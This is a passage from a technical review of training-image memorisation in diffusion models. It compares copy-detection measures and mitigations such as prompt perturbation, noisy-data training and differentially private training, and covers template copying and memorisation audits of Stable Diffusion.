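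A high CLIP score can also be misleading, because a training image usually fits its own caption and a model that copies it therefore scores well. Zhao and colleagues measured scores of 0.346 for prompts whose images Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduced almost exactly, and 0.299 for a sample of captions from its training data. A mitigation that replaced every copy with a good new picture might therefore lower the score by about 0.05, and only a larger fall would suggest a problem.

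Copies can also look damaged. Huang and colleagues found that memorised prompts often give pictures with broken textures and oversharpened edges when used with PNDM, the default sampling program of Stable Diffusion 1. The large text signal makes each step too long, and the error builds up because PNDM combines the predictions of several steps. With DDIM, another common program, the finished copies look clean, even though the intermediate pictures go wrong in a similar way.

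A damaged picture does not prove that a mitigation has worked, because the same prompts can produce damaged copies without any mitigation. Comparisons should also use the same sampler throughout. Otherwise, switching from PNDM to DDIM could make the outputs look better while the model kept copying.

Huang and colleagues based a mitigation on the long steps. They recorded the usual step lengths for 50 ordinary prompts, and when a step in a new generation falls outside that range, their program scales it back while the picture is still forming. This adds about 0.01 seconds per picture. Methods that alter only the start of generation can fail because the picture may drift back towards the training image in later steps.

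### Setting a minimum quality first

Most mitigations have a strength setting, such as the number of random tokens. With enough random tokens, the original prompt and the training image paired with it would hardly affect the output, so judging mitigations by similarity alone would favour adding too many.

Zhao and colleagues therefore fixed a minimum CLIP score before comparing methods. They set it at 0.254, which is 15% below the 0.299 that Stable Diffusion 1.4 achieved on its training captions. For each method, they reported the setting with the lowest SSCD similarity among those whose CLIP score stayed above this minimum. They used only prompts with an initial similarity above 0.7, because every method looks effective on prompts that hardly trigger copying.

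| Method | SSCD similarity | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.875 | 0.346 |
| Random tokens | 0.328 | 0.263 |
| Optimised embedding | 0.115 | 0.267 |
| Rescaled attention | 0.113 | 0.258 |
| Zhao and colleagues, attention only | 0.109 | 0.282 |
| Zhao and colleagues, full method | 0.079 | 0.266 |

These figures are for near-exact copies. The attention part of Zhao and colleagues' method weakens the tokens with unusually high attention in each prompt, instead of always treating the same markers. The full method also pushes each step away from what the original prompt would have produced.

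At similar CLIP scores, random tokens leave almost three times as much similarity to training images as optimised embeddings or rescaled attention. Setting a minimum CLIP score makes the comparison fairer, but the minimum applies to an average, so a method could still ruin some pictures if others scored well enough to compensate. Zhao and colleagues also chose each method's setting by its results on the test prompts, which makes all the scores somewhat optimistic.

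Optimised embeddings do far better here than in the comparison by Huang and colleagues, where 46% of outputs remained above 0.5. Different settings may explain much of the gap. Huang and colleagues used a target of 3 for the text signal. If they optimised one picture at a time, that target would have left most trigger prompts unchanged, since Majhi and Bagchi found a median signal of 2.5 before any mitigation. It is therefore hard to tell from a method's name alone how much copying it prevents.

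The choice of prompts also affects the results. Many studies use a list of 500 prompts that Ryan Webster published in 2023. Kim and No found that some prompts trigger a copy only with particular starting noise, while others produce badly degraded pictures or match a training image other than the intended one. They kept only prompts that reproduced a single training image with ten different starting noises, and added more from MemBench to reach 458.

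In the most recent comparison, *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (November 2026), Lian, Cai and colleagues ran each method at four strengths and plotted SSCD similarity against CLIP score, which avoids having to choose a minimum. At any given CLIP score, their own method had lower similarity than the six others, which included random tokens, optimised embeddings and rescaled attention. The six did not include Zhao and colleagues' method.

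Each cross-attention layer is made up of parallel units called attention heads. Lian and colleagues look for the heads whose attention changes most between the real prompt and an empty one, and remove the part of those heads' output that the prompt added. Doing this in the first four of 16 layers reduced the similarity from 0.512 to 0.158 and the CLIP score from 0.301 to 0.259. Doing it in all 16 layers reduced the similarity to 0.069, the lowest in their tests, but also reduced the CLIP score to 0.174.

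Lian and colleagues also tested how much the choice of heads matters by weakening three heads in each of the first four layers. Weakening the three that responded most to the prompt reduced similarity the most, while weakening the three that responded least barely reduced it. Weakening three heads chosen at random reduced it moderately, which they attribute to random choices sometimes including the heads that drive the copying.

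## Training on noisy images from the start

If noise is added to the photographs before training, the model never receives the detail that the noise destroyed, so it cannot store that detail. A model trained on clean photographs may have stored any of their detail, and noise added later to its weights, prompts or outputs has to destroy or hide whatever was stored.

### One noisy copy of each photograph

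Ordinary diffusion training also adds noise to its images, but this doesn't protect them from being memorised, because the program adds fresh noise each time it uses an image and scores the network against the clean original. Even without the original, the fresh noise would average out. The average of 100 noisy versions of an image has only a tenth of the noise of a single version.

Withholding detail requires adding noise to each photograph once, saving the result and training only on the saved copy. Every pass then starts from the same noisy file, so averaging across passes doesn't remove the noise. Duplicates are an exception, because if the same photograph appears 16 times and each copy gets its own noise, the average of the 16 has a quarter of the noise.

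A model that imitated its noisy training images would generate noisy pictures. Ambient Diffusion, a family of methods that began in 2023 with photographs that had missing pixels, aims to train models on damaged pictures so that they generate clean ones. This is possible because the noise hides much more about each photograph than about the collection. Suppose every clean pixel is either 0 or 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3. A single noisy value of 0.5 could have come from either, but a histogram of thousands of noisy values has peaks near 0 and 1, which reveal what clean pixels look like.

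### How a model learns clean images from noisy ones

In *Consistent Diffusion Meets Tweedie* (2024), Daras, Dimakis and Daskalakis worked out the method for Gaussian noise. The program takes a saved copy with noise level σₙ, adds more noise until the total level is σ, and trains the network to recover the saved copy.

The noise in the resulting picture has variance σ², of which σₙ² was in the saved copy and the rest is new. Because both parts are Gaussian, the best guess at the saved copy lies on the line between the noisier picture and the best guess at the clean photograph:

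guess at saved copy = (1 − σₙ²/σ²) · guess at clean photograph + (σₙ²/σ²) · noisier picture.

A network that can remove the new noise can therefore remove all of it by going further in the same direction. With σₙ = 1 and σ = 2, the best guess for the saved copy is three quarters of the way from the noisier picture to the best guess for the clean photograph. If a pixel is 10 in the noisier picture and the best guess for the saved copy is 7, the best guess for the clean photograph is 6.

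This works only for noise levels above σₙ, because the program has no training images with less noise than the saved copies. For the lower levels, Daras and colleagues use a consistency rule. Suppose the network's best guess for a very noisy picture is a blur of a smiling face and a serious one. Continuing generation from that picture sometimes leads towards the smile and sometimes towards the serious face, and the guesses become sharper. The average of these sharper guesses should equal the earlier blur, and training penalises the network when they do not match.

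Daras and colleagues prove that only one set of guesses is both correct above noise level σₙ and consistent at every noise level, and that a model would learn this same set from unlimited clean data. The proof assumes unlimited noisy images and a network flexible enough to fit the objective perfectly. In practice, they check consistency over one short generation step at a time, because longer checks would slow training too much.

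### Fine-tuning on noisy faces

For their main experiment, Daras and colleagues took Stable Diffusion XL, a larger successor to the models in the previous section, and trained it further on FFHQ, a standard collection of face photographs. Stable Diffusion XL works on compressed versions of images, so they added the noise to the compressed versions. At their medium setting, each saved copy was about 0.53 times the compressed image plus 0.85 times the noise.

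To measure memorisation, they made the training faces noisier than the copies the model had trained on, then had the model generate a clean picture from each. They used DINOv2, the network that Stein and colleagues used to describe image content, to measure how similar each result was to its nearest training image. The similarities were lower for the model trained on medium-noise copies than for one trained on clean faces. Both models started from equally noisy images, so the difference must come from what each model added.

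Similarity could also fall because the pictures are blurrier. Without the consistency rule, outputs became blurry as the training noise increased, but with it, image quality stayed close to the clean-trained model's up to the medium setting. The models were also about equally good at denoising 32 evaluation faces. At the highest noise level tested, the average squared error was 0.3377 after training on medium noise and 0.3369 after training on low noise. Lower image quality therefore probably does not fully explain the drop in similarity, provided that the model in the comparison used the consistency rule.

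Both models also started from Stable Diffusion XL, whose makers do not disclose its training set. If it had already trained on some of these faces, later training on noisy copies would not have removed them. The same hint method recovered near-identical versions of many pictures from the web collection LAION, which suggests the starting model had memorised a good deal.

The consistency rule also lengthens training, and in preliminary experiments the method failed when the training set had fewer than 100 images. *How Much is a Noisy Image Worth?* and *Ambient Diffusion Omni: Training Good Models with Bad Data* (2025) continued this line of work.

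### Noisy copies for the high-noise steps only

In *Does Generation Require Memorization?* (2026, first released in 2025), Shah, Kalavasis and colleagues train the network on saved noisy copies for all noise levels above σₙ and on the clean photographs for all levels below it. They divide the training this way because the model settles the overall layout early in generation, when the picture is mostly noise, and adds fine detail later. The model can still learn sharp textures from the clean images, so it doesn't need the consistency rule.

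They trained models from scratch on 300 to 3,000 images and measured the DINOv2 similarity between each output and its nearest training image. For each dataset they set three similarity thresholds, meant to mark possible, partial and exact copies. They measured image quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the features an image-recognition network extracts from generated and real pictures. A lower FID is better. They chose σₙ so that the FID roughly matched that of ordinary training.

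| Training images | FID, ordinary | FID, mixed method | Exact copies, ordinary | Exact copies, mixed method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 300 | 25.1 | 23.9 | 56.6% | 9.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | 10.5 | 10.4 | 43.4% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 3,000 | 14.7 | 14.3 | 0.08% | 0.06% |
| Faces, 300 | 16.2 | 15.1 | 47.9% | 29.9% |
| Faces, 1,000 | 12.3 | 11.3 | 33.9% | 7.5% |
| Faces, 3,000 | 6.4 | 6.5 | 0.46% | 0.42% |
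| ImageNet, 1,000 | 50.2 | 47.2 | 25.9% | 5.5% |
| ImageNet, 3,000 | 40.7 | 39.9 | 6.1% | 4.0% |

The method helps most on small datasets, where ordinary training produces the most copies. With 3,000 faces or CIFAR-10 images, ordinary training produced hardly any exact copies.

Some copies only became less exact. With 300 CIFAR-10 images, exact copies fell by 47 percentage points, but the share of outputs between the lowest and highest thresholds rose from 22% to 35%. Even with the mixed method, 45% of outputs were at least possible copies.

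The method did little by itself on text-to-image models. When Shah and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on 10,000 captioned pictures, the method lowered the average similarity only from 0.378 to 0.373, because the captions were causing the copying. Wen and colleagues' mitigation, which targets the text, lowered it to 0.208, and combining the two lowered it to 0.192.

### Low similarity and poor images

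Shah and colleagues also trained models only on damaged images, with either missing pixels or noise. Their results for 300 faces show why similarity scores alone could not have established that the mixed method works.

| Training method, 300 faces | Outputs above 0.85 | Outputs above 0.9 | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 63.4% | 47.9% | 16.2 |
| Images with missing pixels | 53.7% | 30.3% | 23.4 |
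| Noisy images only | 29.1% | 10.6% | 27.9 |
| Mixed method | 49.7% | 29.9% | 15.1 |

Training on noisy images alone gives the lowest similarity by far, but also the worst image quality. The mixed method produces better images than training on images with missing pixels (FID 15.1 versus 23.4), but the share of outputs with similarity above 0.9 is almost the same for both, so that share alone does not reflect the difference in quality.

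The FID helps because Shah and colleagues compared 50,000 outputs with 50,000 real images, far more than the 300 used in training. A model that only reproduces 300 faces has a poor FID even if every face is sharp, because its outputs are less varied than the real images. Grain and blur normally worsen the FID too. We would therefore expect lower similarity and a slightly better FID if new faces had replaced some of the copies, whereas damage to the copies would be unlikely to produce both changes.

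But the FID describes a whole set of outputs, so it cannot show whether the remaining possible copies are new faces that happen to resemble a training image or training images with altered detail. To find out, someone would have to compare each possible copy with the training image it resembles.

### What the theory proves

Shah and colleagues prove that if the high-noise part of training were perfect, the image at noise level σₙ during generation would be exactly one of the saved noisy copies, so the model would have memorised those copies. They compare this with ordinary training on a single photograph, where a perfect model would produce the photograph plus fresh noise at σₙ in each run. An observer could then recover the photograph by averaging many runs. With the mixed method, every run would give the same noisy copy, so averaging would not remove the noise.

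This result covers generation only down to σₙ. Below that level, the network trains on clean photographs, and a perfectly trained network would turn the noisy copy back into a training image, usually the one it came from. If the parts above and below σₙ were both perfect, the finished model would still produce only copies. Shah and colleagues conjecture that joining the two parts avoids copying under reasonable smoothness assumptions, but they do not prove it. The reduction they measured depends on real networks not reaching the optimum.

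Another theorem concerns whether good generation requires memorisation at all. It adapts an argument about classifiers by Vitaly Feldman. Suppose a training set of 1,000 photographs contains one heron. If herons make up one in a thousand of all photographs, a model that fails to fit this one will do badly on a noticeable share of new pictures. If they make up one in a million, it loses almost nothing. The model cannot tell which is true, so on average it does better to fit the heron. The theorem puts this as

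total error ≥ error on unseen images + τ₁ · error on images that are the only one of their kind,

where τ₁ is large if many kinds of image are about as rare as one per training set.

Heavy noise makes different kinds of image hard to tell apart. With enough noise, a picture of a heron looks like a picture of a stork, so the two merge into a larger group and the heron is no longer the only one of its kind. τ₁ then falls, and a model can do well without fitting individual images. Shah and colleagues conclude that good generation requires memorisation only at low noise.

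They prove the merging only for pairs of groups shaped like bell curves, with a total variation distance of at most 1/600 on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. Such groups are almost indistinguishable before anyone adds noise, unlike photographs of herons and cars. The conclusion may well hold more widely, since enough noise makes any two pictures look alike, but the proof does not establish how much noise real photographs need.

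### Which noise levels cause the copying

Dodson, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle*, more directly identified the noise levels at which copying arises. They trained one diffusion model on 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and another on all 50,000. They then switched between the models while generating each image, using one for a range of noise levels and the other for the rest. They counted copies among 256 outputs with the usual ratio test, at a cut-off of 1/3 on plain distances.

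| Noise levels handed to the other model | Copies, mainly the 1,000-photograph model | Copies, mainly the 50,000-photograph model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | 0% |
| Above 8.4 | 93.0% | 0% |
| 0.14 to 8.4 | 0% | 92.2% |
| Below 0.14 | 91.0% | 0% |

Whether the outputs were copies depended on which model handled the middle range. The model trained on 1,000 photographs could generate all the fine detail without causing copying.

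Their explanation combines two conditions. At high noise, the perfect guess for a noisy picture blends so many training images that it resembles none of them. At low noise, the perfect guess is nearly a single photograph, but the network learns it only for pictures very close to the training images. Noise of level σ nearly always has the same length, so the noisy versions of each photograph form a thin shell around it. When σ is small, the shells are small, so a new picture rarely falls inside one and the network has to generalise. The "danger zone" lies in between, where one photograph dominates the guess and the shells still cover most of the pictures the model processes during generation.

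To test this, Dodson and colleagues trained a model on 2,000 CIFAR-10 cars and left out all noise levels from 1 to 5. The memorisation rate fell from 78.8% to 0.7%, and the FID improved from 3.72 to 2.35, which makes it unlikely that the model was still producing copies but damaging them. On 1,024 small greyscale photographs of faces, leaving out a range of noise levels around the danger zone reduced the rate from 75% to 9%. Narrower gaps in the middle of that range gave a better balance between reducing copying and preserving quality.

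These results help to explain why the choice of σₙ matters in the mixed method. On 300 faces, Shah and colleagues found that values from 0.4 to 4 worked well, but copying returned at higher values. If σₙ lies above the danger zone, the network learns the whole zone from clean photographs. For the grey faces, the zone ran from about 0.55 to 1.3. The two groups used the same basic diffusion design, so their noise scales should be comparable, although the zone shifts with the dataset.

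Noise on the training images should therefore be strong enough to matter in the middle range, and a light grain would be too weak. The 16 grey levels of noise that let a CIFAR-10 copy pass the stricter ratio test correspond to a noise level of only about 0.13 on this scale. A model trained on images with that much noise would still receive nearly all the information that identifies each photograph in the middle range, and might learn to reproduce the grainy version.

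The experiments also suggest that noisy copies may be unnecessary. Dodson and colleagues withheld no detail from their model, which trained on clean cars at every other noise level. But they measured only its outputs, so the weights could still hold traces of the photographs. Shah and colleagues state that their method gives no privacy guarantee either.

### Training with a proven limit

Differential privacy provides such a guarantee. It limits how much any one image can change the result of training. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two training sets D and D′ that differ by one image and any set S of possible results,

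Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Under differential privacy, adding an image to the training set can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. In their survey of private synthetic data, *How to DP-fy Your Data*, Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe the aim as keeping each person "hidden in the crowd".

The usual method is DP-SGD. In ordinary training, the program calculates a gradient for each image in a batch, which is the change of weights that would most improve the model on that image. It then averages the gradients and updates the weights. DP-SGD first shortens any gradient g longer than a limit C by multiplying it by C/|g|, so no image can change the batch's sum by more than C. It then adds Gaussian noise to the sum, with a standard deviation proportional to C. The noise is large enough to hide whether any one image was present,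 but not what many images have in common, because their shared contributions add up. Each step reveals a little about the training images, so the program tracks the total and chooses the noise to keep it within ε.

The limit applies to the weights, so it also applies to anything anyone later does with them, including averaging outputs or repeatedly adding and removing noise, as Verma and colleagues did. The proof also doesn't use a similarity threshold, which a grainy copy could evade.

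The strength of the guarantee depends heavily on ε. With ε = 1, the share of training images that Nasr and colleagues could identify at a false-alarm rate of 1% would fall from 70% to at most about 2.7%, since e is about 2.7. With ε = 10, e^ε is about 22,000 and the bound allows almost any success rate. *Decomposing Private Image Generation via Coarse-to-Fine Wavelet Modeling* (2026) describes the guarantee as preventing an adversary from telling whether the training set contained a given example, but that description is too strong for ε = 10.

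A large ε can still prevent detailed copying. Suppose a model trained without a certain photograph has a one in a billion chance of ever producing a near-copy of it. After private training on the photograph with ε = 10, the chance is at most 22 in a million, plus δ. For CIFAR-10, researchers commonly set δ at about two in a million.

Adding noise to the photographs themselves could give a similar guarantee, but the noise would have to be impractically strong. With pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), two CIFAR-10 images can be up to √3,072, or about 55, apart. For ε = 1 and δ = 1/100,000, the standard formula for Gaussian noise then gives a standard deviation of about 270 times the range from black to white. DP-SGD needs far less noise because it only has to hide one image's contribution to a sum.

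### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers one image at a time. If a photograph appears k times, the factor e^ε becomes e^(kε), and δ grows too. CelebA, a collection often used to test private training, has about 202,600 photographs of 10,177 celebrities, or about 20 per person. With ε = 1, the factor for all of one person's photographs is e²⁰, or about 485 million, which is too large to limit anything in practice. The model may not reproduce that person's face, but the proof no longer rules it out. Removing duplicates helps with repeated photographs. Defining the guarantee per person is also possible, but it requires more noise.

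Differential privacy also does not stop a model from learning what many images share. This makes the method useful, and Ponomareva and colleagues say that private synthetic data should preserve the overall trends of the original. Some methods rely on this. *From Easy to Hard++* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026), for example, begins training with "central images", which are averages of many clipped photographs plus noise. An average of thousands of faces shows a face but no particular person. Similarly, a model could still learn to reproduce a film character who appears in thousands of training images.

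The guarantee also covers only the images in the private stage of training. In *DP-SAPF*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) privately fine-tune Stable Diffusion on sensitive images, and they acknowledge that these images may overlap with its original training data. If a sensitive photograph was already in LAION, Stable Diffusion could have memorised it before the private stage began.

### The cost in quality

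The table gives the FID scores from the two papers by Gong and colleagues. The last column gives the score for the same method, or a closely similar one, without privacy. Camelyon is a collection of microscope images of human tissue.

| Images and starting point | ε = 1 | ε = 10 | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, from scratch | 120.4 | 69.0 | not reported |
| CelebA, from scratch | 48.0 | 20.0 | 7.0 |
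| Camelyon, from scratch | 31.0 | 20.3 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 32.1 | 24.6 | 12.9 |

Even at ε = 10, privacy roughly doubles or triples the FID. (For the last row, the *DP-SAPF* paper gives an FID of 26.6 in another comparison at ε = 10.) Privacy can make less difference when the images are used for other purposes. When Gong and colleagues trained a classifier on generated CelebA faces, it reached 95.2% accuracy with ε = 10 and 95.3% without privacy.

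Training can also fail completely. An earlier method for adapting Stable Diffusion to CIFAR-10 produced images with an FID of 384 at ε = 10, and a classifier trained on them was right only 13.3% of the time, barely better than guessing. In some layers the noise was much larger than the gradients. Leaving the middle block of the network unchanged reduced the FID to 31.3. *DPImageBench* (2025), a benchmark for private image generators, reports that current methods still have difficulty at high resolution.

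A low similarity score from one of these collapsed models would not show how well the privacy protection works, but the guarantee holds regardless of image quality. The quality scores show only how much the guarantee degrades the images. All of these experiments used at least 45,000 training images. With Shah and colleagues' 300 images, each batch would be small and the noise much larger relative to the average gradient.

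Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Data in Image Synthesis via PAC-Private Adaptation for Diffusion Models*, attribute DP-SGD's loss of quality to the noise it adds at every step and to its guarantee, which has to hold for the worst possible training set. They instead train a small add-on to a public model without adding noise. They repeat the training on resampled versions of the data to see how the add-on's weights vary, then add noise once to the finished weights, with more in the directions where the weights vary most. Gegenfurtner and colleagues, by contrast, chose their random changes by the curvature of the loss.

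The resulting guarantee is narrower than differential privacy. It limits how much better an attacker can reconstruct a training image than someone who knows only what such images generally look like. Miao and colleagues deliberately excluded whatever an attacker could have guessed anyway, so if the training photographs show private faces in front of ordinary trees and cars, the guarantee covers the faces but does not count the trees and cars as sensitive. They usually obtained better images than with DP-SGD at the same level of protection against reconstruction, including on small datasets.

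## Copied parts and layouts of training images

A model can reproduce most of a photograph exactly and change the rest completely, whereas noise changes every pixel of a copy a little. The usual measures often count such a partial copy as new. The best-known example comes from the flooring company Shaw Floors, whose product pictures show the same furnished room with a different floor each time. When a prompt names one of these floors, Stable Diffusion often draws the room with some other floor. The room is copied even if the whole picture doesn't closely match any training photograph.

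### Template memorisation

In template memorisation, a model reproduces a layout shared by many training images while details such as colour or texture vary. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, found this kind of copying while looking for a way to extract training images with less computation. Captions that trigger copies tend to give a clear picture after a single generation step, while other captions give a blur. Webster used this difference to score two million captions of heavily duplicated images and examined the top 30,000. Some gave clear pictures that matched no training image exactly. Many of these were shop photographs that exist in many versions, with one region, such as the carpet, changing between them. Webster called such outputs "template verbatims".

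To recognise these copies, Webster searched for the training images most similar to each output and then hid the changing region with a mask. The remaining distance is

min |m ⊙ (xₖ − gⱼ)|²,

where gⱼ is one of several outputs for a caption, xₖ is one of the training images found by the search, and m is 0 in the changing region and 1 elsewhere. The minimum runs over all pairs of output and training image.

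| Model | Duplicates removed before training? | Copies of the caption's own image | Copies of another image | Template copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | no | 71 | 37 | 45 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | yes | 4 | 0 | 21 |
| DeepFloyd IF | yes | 2 | 0 | 15 |
| Midjourney 4 | unknown | 2 | 5 | 8 |

Webster reports finding no exact copies from Stable Diffusion 2. Removing duplicates seems to prevent most exact copying but much less template copying, probably because duplicate-detection programs compare whole images and so keep a hundred pictures of one room if the floors differ enough. Webster found that template images had few duplicates when compared whole, and suggested that they would have many if a mask hid the region that changes.

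Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences* that about 85% of Stable Diffusion 2's known memorised prompts begin with "Shaw Floors". Much of what researchers know about copying by this model therefore comes from one company's catalogue.

Webster's masks also miss some visually obvious copies, because the comparison fails if the output slightly crops or rescales the photograph, or moves a copied piece elsewhere.

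### Scores for the whole image

A distance threshold can miss a copied room if the floor has changed. Suppose the floor fills 40% of the picture and differs from the floor in the training photograph by 0.3 per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Even if every other pixel is identical, the distance between the two pictures is 0.3 × √0.4, or 0.19, which is above the threshold of 0.15 that Carlini and colleagues used for Stable Diffusion in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*. The ratio test also misses the copy, as it does with other near-duplicates, because the training set contains many versions of the room.

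SSCD similarity has a related weakness. In *Exploring Local Memorization in Diffusion Models via Bright Ending Attention*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) show outputs that copy the same part of a training image and differ only slightly elsewhere, yet some have a similarity above 0.5 and others below. They argue that a measure should compare only the copied region. They locate this region using the attention from each part of the image to the marker at the end of the prompt. In the last generation step, this attention is normally close to zero, but it stays high over copied areas.

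A later paper by the same group, *Enhancing Privacy-Utility Trade-offs to Mitigate Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), describes the resulting score as the pixel distance within the copied region, counted only when the output's SSCD similarity is above 0.5. But if that similarity is for the whole image, the score leaves out partial copies below 0.5, which were the reason for looking at regions.

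Kim and Lee locate copied regions by checking how freely the model can vary each pixel. In their example, two outputs of 64 × 64 pixels can each vary in 64 independent ways. In one, the variation is spread over the picture, as when an object changes its pose or the light changes. In the other, it is confined to an 8 × 8 patch, and the remaining 4,032 pixels are fixed. Ross and colleagues' measure counts the ways a picture can vary, so it gives the same result for both, although only the second looks like a template copy.

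A pixel may also be fixed without being copied, for instance if the prompt asks for a black background. Kim and Lee therefore subtract how tightly the model constrains each pixel when it has no prompt. They tested the resulting maps on template copies from Stable Diffusion 1.4, using Webster's masks as the correct answer. The area shared by map and mask, as a fraction of the area covered by either, was 0.90 with the subtraction and 0.59 without it. The attention method scored 0.75, and marking the whole picture as copied scored 0.56. Because these maps come from the model's predictions, grain added to the finished picture would not change them.

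### Comparing foreground and background separately

Di, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models*, argue that it matters which part a model copies. A copied colour scheme in the background does little harm, but a copied artwork may infringe copyright even if it fills only a small area. Their method, FB-Mem, works as follows:

1. A segmentation program divides the output and a training image into foreground and background.
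2. FB-Mem calculates three similarities: between the whole pictures, between the foregrounds and between the backgrounds.
3. If the similarity of the whole pictures reaches a threshold, the output counts as a verbatim copy.
4. If it does not, but the foregrounds reach the threshold, the output counts as a foreground copy.
5. If only the backgrounds reach it, the output counts as a background copy. Otherwise it counts as not memorised.

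Segmentation can fail, especially in poor-quality images. If the foreground seems to cover 3% or less of the output, FB-Mem compares the whole output with the training image's foreground instead.

The similarity measure is MS-SSIM, an extension of an older measure called SSIM. SSIM compares patches at the same position in two pictures:

SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + c₁)(2σ₁₂ + c₂) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + c₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + c₂)).

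Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the patches' average brightness, σ₁² and σ₂² are their variances, σ₁₂ is their covariance, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical patches score 1. MS-SSIM repeats the contrast and structure comparisons on smaller and smaller versions of the pictures and combines the results.

Noise affects both measures. Suppose an output is an exact copy plus independent noise with standard deviation s. The means and the covariance stay about the same, but the output's variance rises from σ² to σ² + s². If we ignore SSIM's small constants, SSIM becomes 2σ²/(2σ² + s²), which falls below 0.8 once s exceeds 0.71σ.

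MS-SSIM tolerates more noise than SSIM, because shrinking a picture to half its width averages neighbouring pixels and halves the noise. With five equally weighted sizes, and a picture whose contrast is the same at every size, the score stays above 0.8 until s is about 1.5σ. In a patch whose brightness varies by 20 grey levels, this is about 30 grey levels of noise, compared with 14 for SSIM. The limit is much lower for a plain wall or sky. Noise would therefore spoil the match between plain backgrounds first, and FB-Mem could then classify a verbatim copy as only a foreground copy.

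### Checking the measures by hand

Di and colleagues tested similarity measures on 1,500 pictures, five from each of 300 prompts known to trigger copies in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They labelled each picture by hand as a verbatim copy, a template copy or not memorised. They used each measure to compare every picture with 498 training images, and kept the highest score. For SSIM and MS-SSIM, the threshold was 0.8 for a verbatim copy and 0.6 for a template copy. For SSCD, the thresholds were 0.7 and 0.5.

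| Distinction | Result | SSIM | MS-SSIM | SSCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copy or not memorised | Detected at 1% false alarms | 89.7% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| | Correct at the fixed threshold | 95.4% | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| Template copy or not memorised | Detected at 1% false alarms | 30.0% | 85.6% | 99.3% |
| | Correct at the fixed threshold | 77.9% | 65.1% | 66.1% |
| Verbatim copy or template copy | Detected at 1% false alarms | 51.7% | 52.8% | 48.9% |
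| | Correct at the fixed threshold | 40.4% | 91.3% | 83.1% |

Di and colleagues chose MS-SSIM partly because, with fixed thresholds, it is the best at distinguishing verbatim copies from template copies. It is also faster: comparing one output with 500 training images takes 24 seconds with MS-SSIM and over five minutes with SSCD. They say SSCD can miss a copy when a small region differs.

SSCD's errors in the table seem to come more from the threshold than from the network. SSCD almost always scored template copies higher than new pictures, yet a third of its classifications were wrong at the fixed threshold. A better threshold would have corrected most of these errors. But that threshold might not work as well in a search through billions of training images, where an output has far more chances to resemble one by accident.

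The hand labels do not test FB-Mem itself, because they don't separate foreground copies from background copies, and the measures in the table compared whole images without segmentation. The published algorithm also blacks out everything outside the foreground in both pictures before comparing them. If the score covers the whole frame, two unrelated small objects could look alike because most of both frames is black. This can't be happening everywhere, since Di and colleagues found little copying when they ran the same 500 prompts on Stable Diffusion 3.

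Dividing images into foreground and background may also work poorly for some templates. In a flooring photograph, a segmentation program would probably label the furniture as foreground and the walls and floor together as background. The new floor would then lower the background's score even though the walls were copied.

### Many training images from one prompt

Di and colleagues found that many memorised prompts lead to several training images, though researchers often assume that each leads to only one. When they made 20 pictures from each of 500 prompts, the pictures from a single prompt matched up to 17 different training images. Related prompts also produce the same copies. For example, several Shaw Floors prompts, run with the same random seed, gave nearly the same series of pictures in the same order.

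The figure of 17 depends on what counts as a different image. If all 17 showed the same room with different floors, we could just as fairly say that the prompt led to a single template.

Di and colleagues then tested mitigations that change the model's weights, unlike the prompt-based ones described earlier. One switches off individual neurons linked to a memorised prompt, one removes 1% of the weights, and one trains the model further. Most of them eliminated more than 90% of verbatim copies. Background copies also became much rarer, but foreground copies persisted.

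Some of this persistence may come from the way FB-Mem sorts outputs. When a mitigation changes only the background of a verbatim copy, the image is reclassified as a foreground copy, so partial success adds to the number of foreground copies. Di and colleagues also scored each change, giving 2 points when a verbatim copy disappeared and 0.5 when it became a foreground copy, and subtracting points when copying got worse. The existing methods averaged between 0.67 and 0.79. A new variant, which switches off neurons for a whole group of related prompts at once, averaged 0.83. It also lowered one measure of image quality from 4.02 to 3.52.

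The points reflect a judgement about harm, and the differences between methods are small. All these mitigation results come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022. Di and colleagues acknowledge that the low rate of copying in Stable Diffusion 3 may mean only that different prompts trigger its copies.

### An audit that found no copies, and then found many

The result of an audit can depend on what counts as one copied item. After certifying 36 memorised images in Stable Diffusion 1.4, Majhi and Bagchi applied the same method to Stable Diffusion 2. They started with 219 prompts known to trigger copies and matched them to captions in the training data. For 197 of the prompts, the matching image was still online, giving 164 distinct images, mostly of Shaw floors. They generated eight pictures from each of these prompts, 1,576 in all, and compared each picture with the training image whose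 caption matched its prompt.

The audit certified none of the 164 images. The median similarity was 0.030, lower than the 0.058 for the control captions. But when Majhi and Bagchi compared each of the 1,576 outputs with all 164 candidates, 1,184 had an SSCD similarity above 0.5 to at least one candidate. Only 40 had a similarity above 0.5 to their own caption's image.

They then grouped similar candidates into 56 families. One family contained 65 pictures of a single room with different floors. Thirty-eight families contained only one picture.

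| What the outputs are compared with | Result |
|---|---|
| The image belonging to the prompt's caption | 0 of 164 images certified |
| Any of the 164 images | 189 of 197 prompts selected |
| Any image in the caption's family | 27 of 56 families selected |

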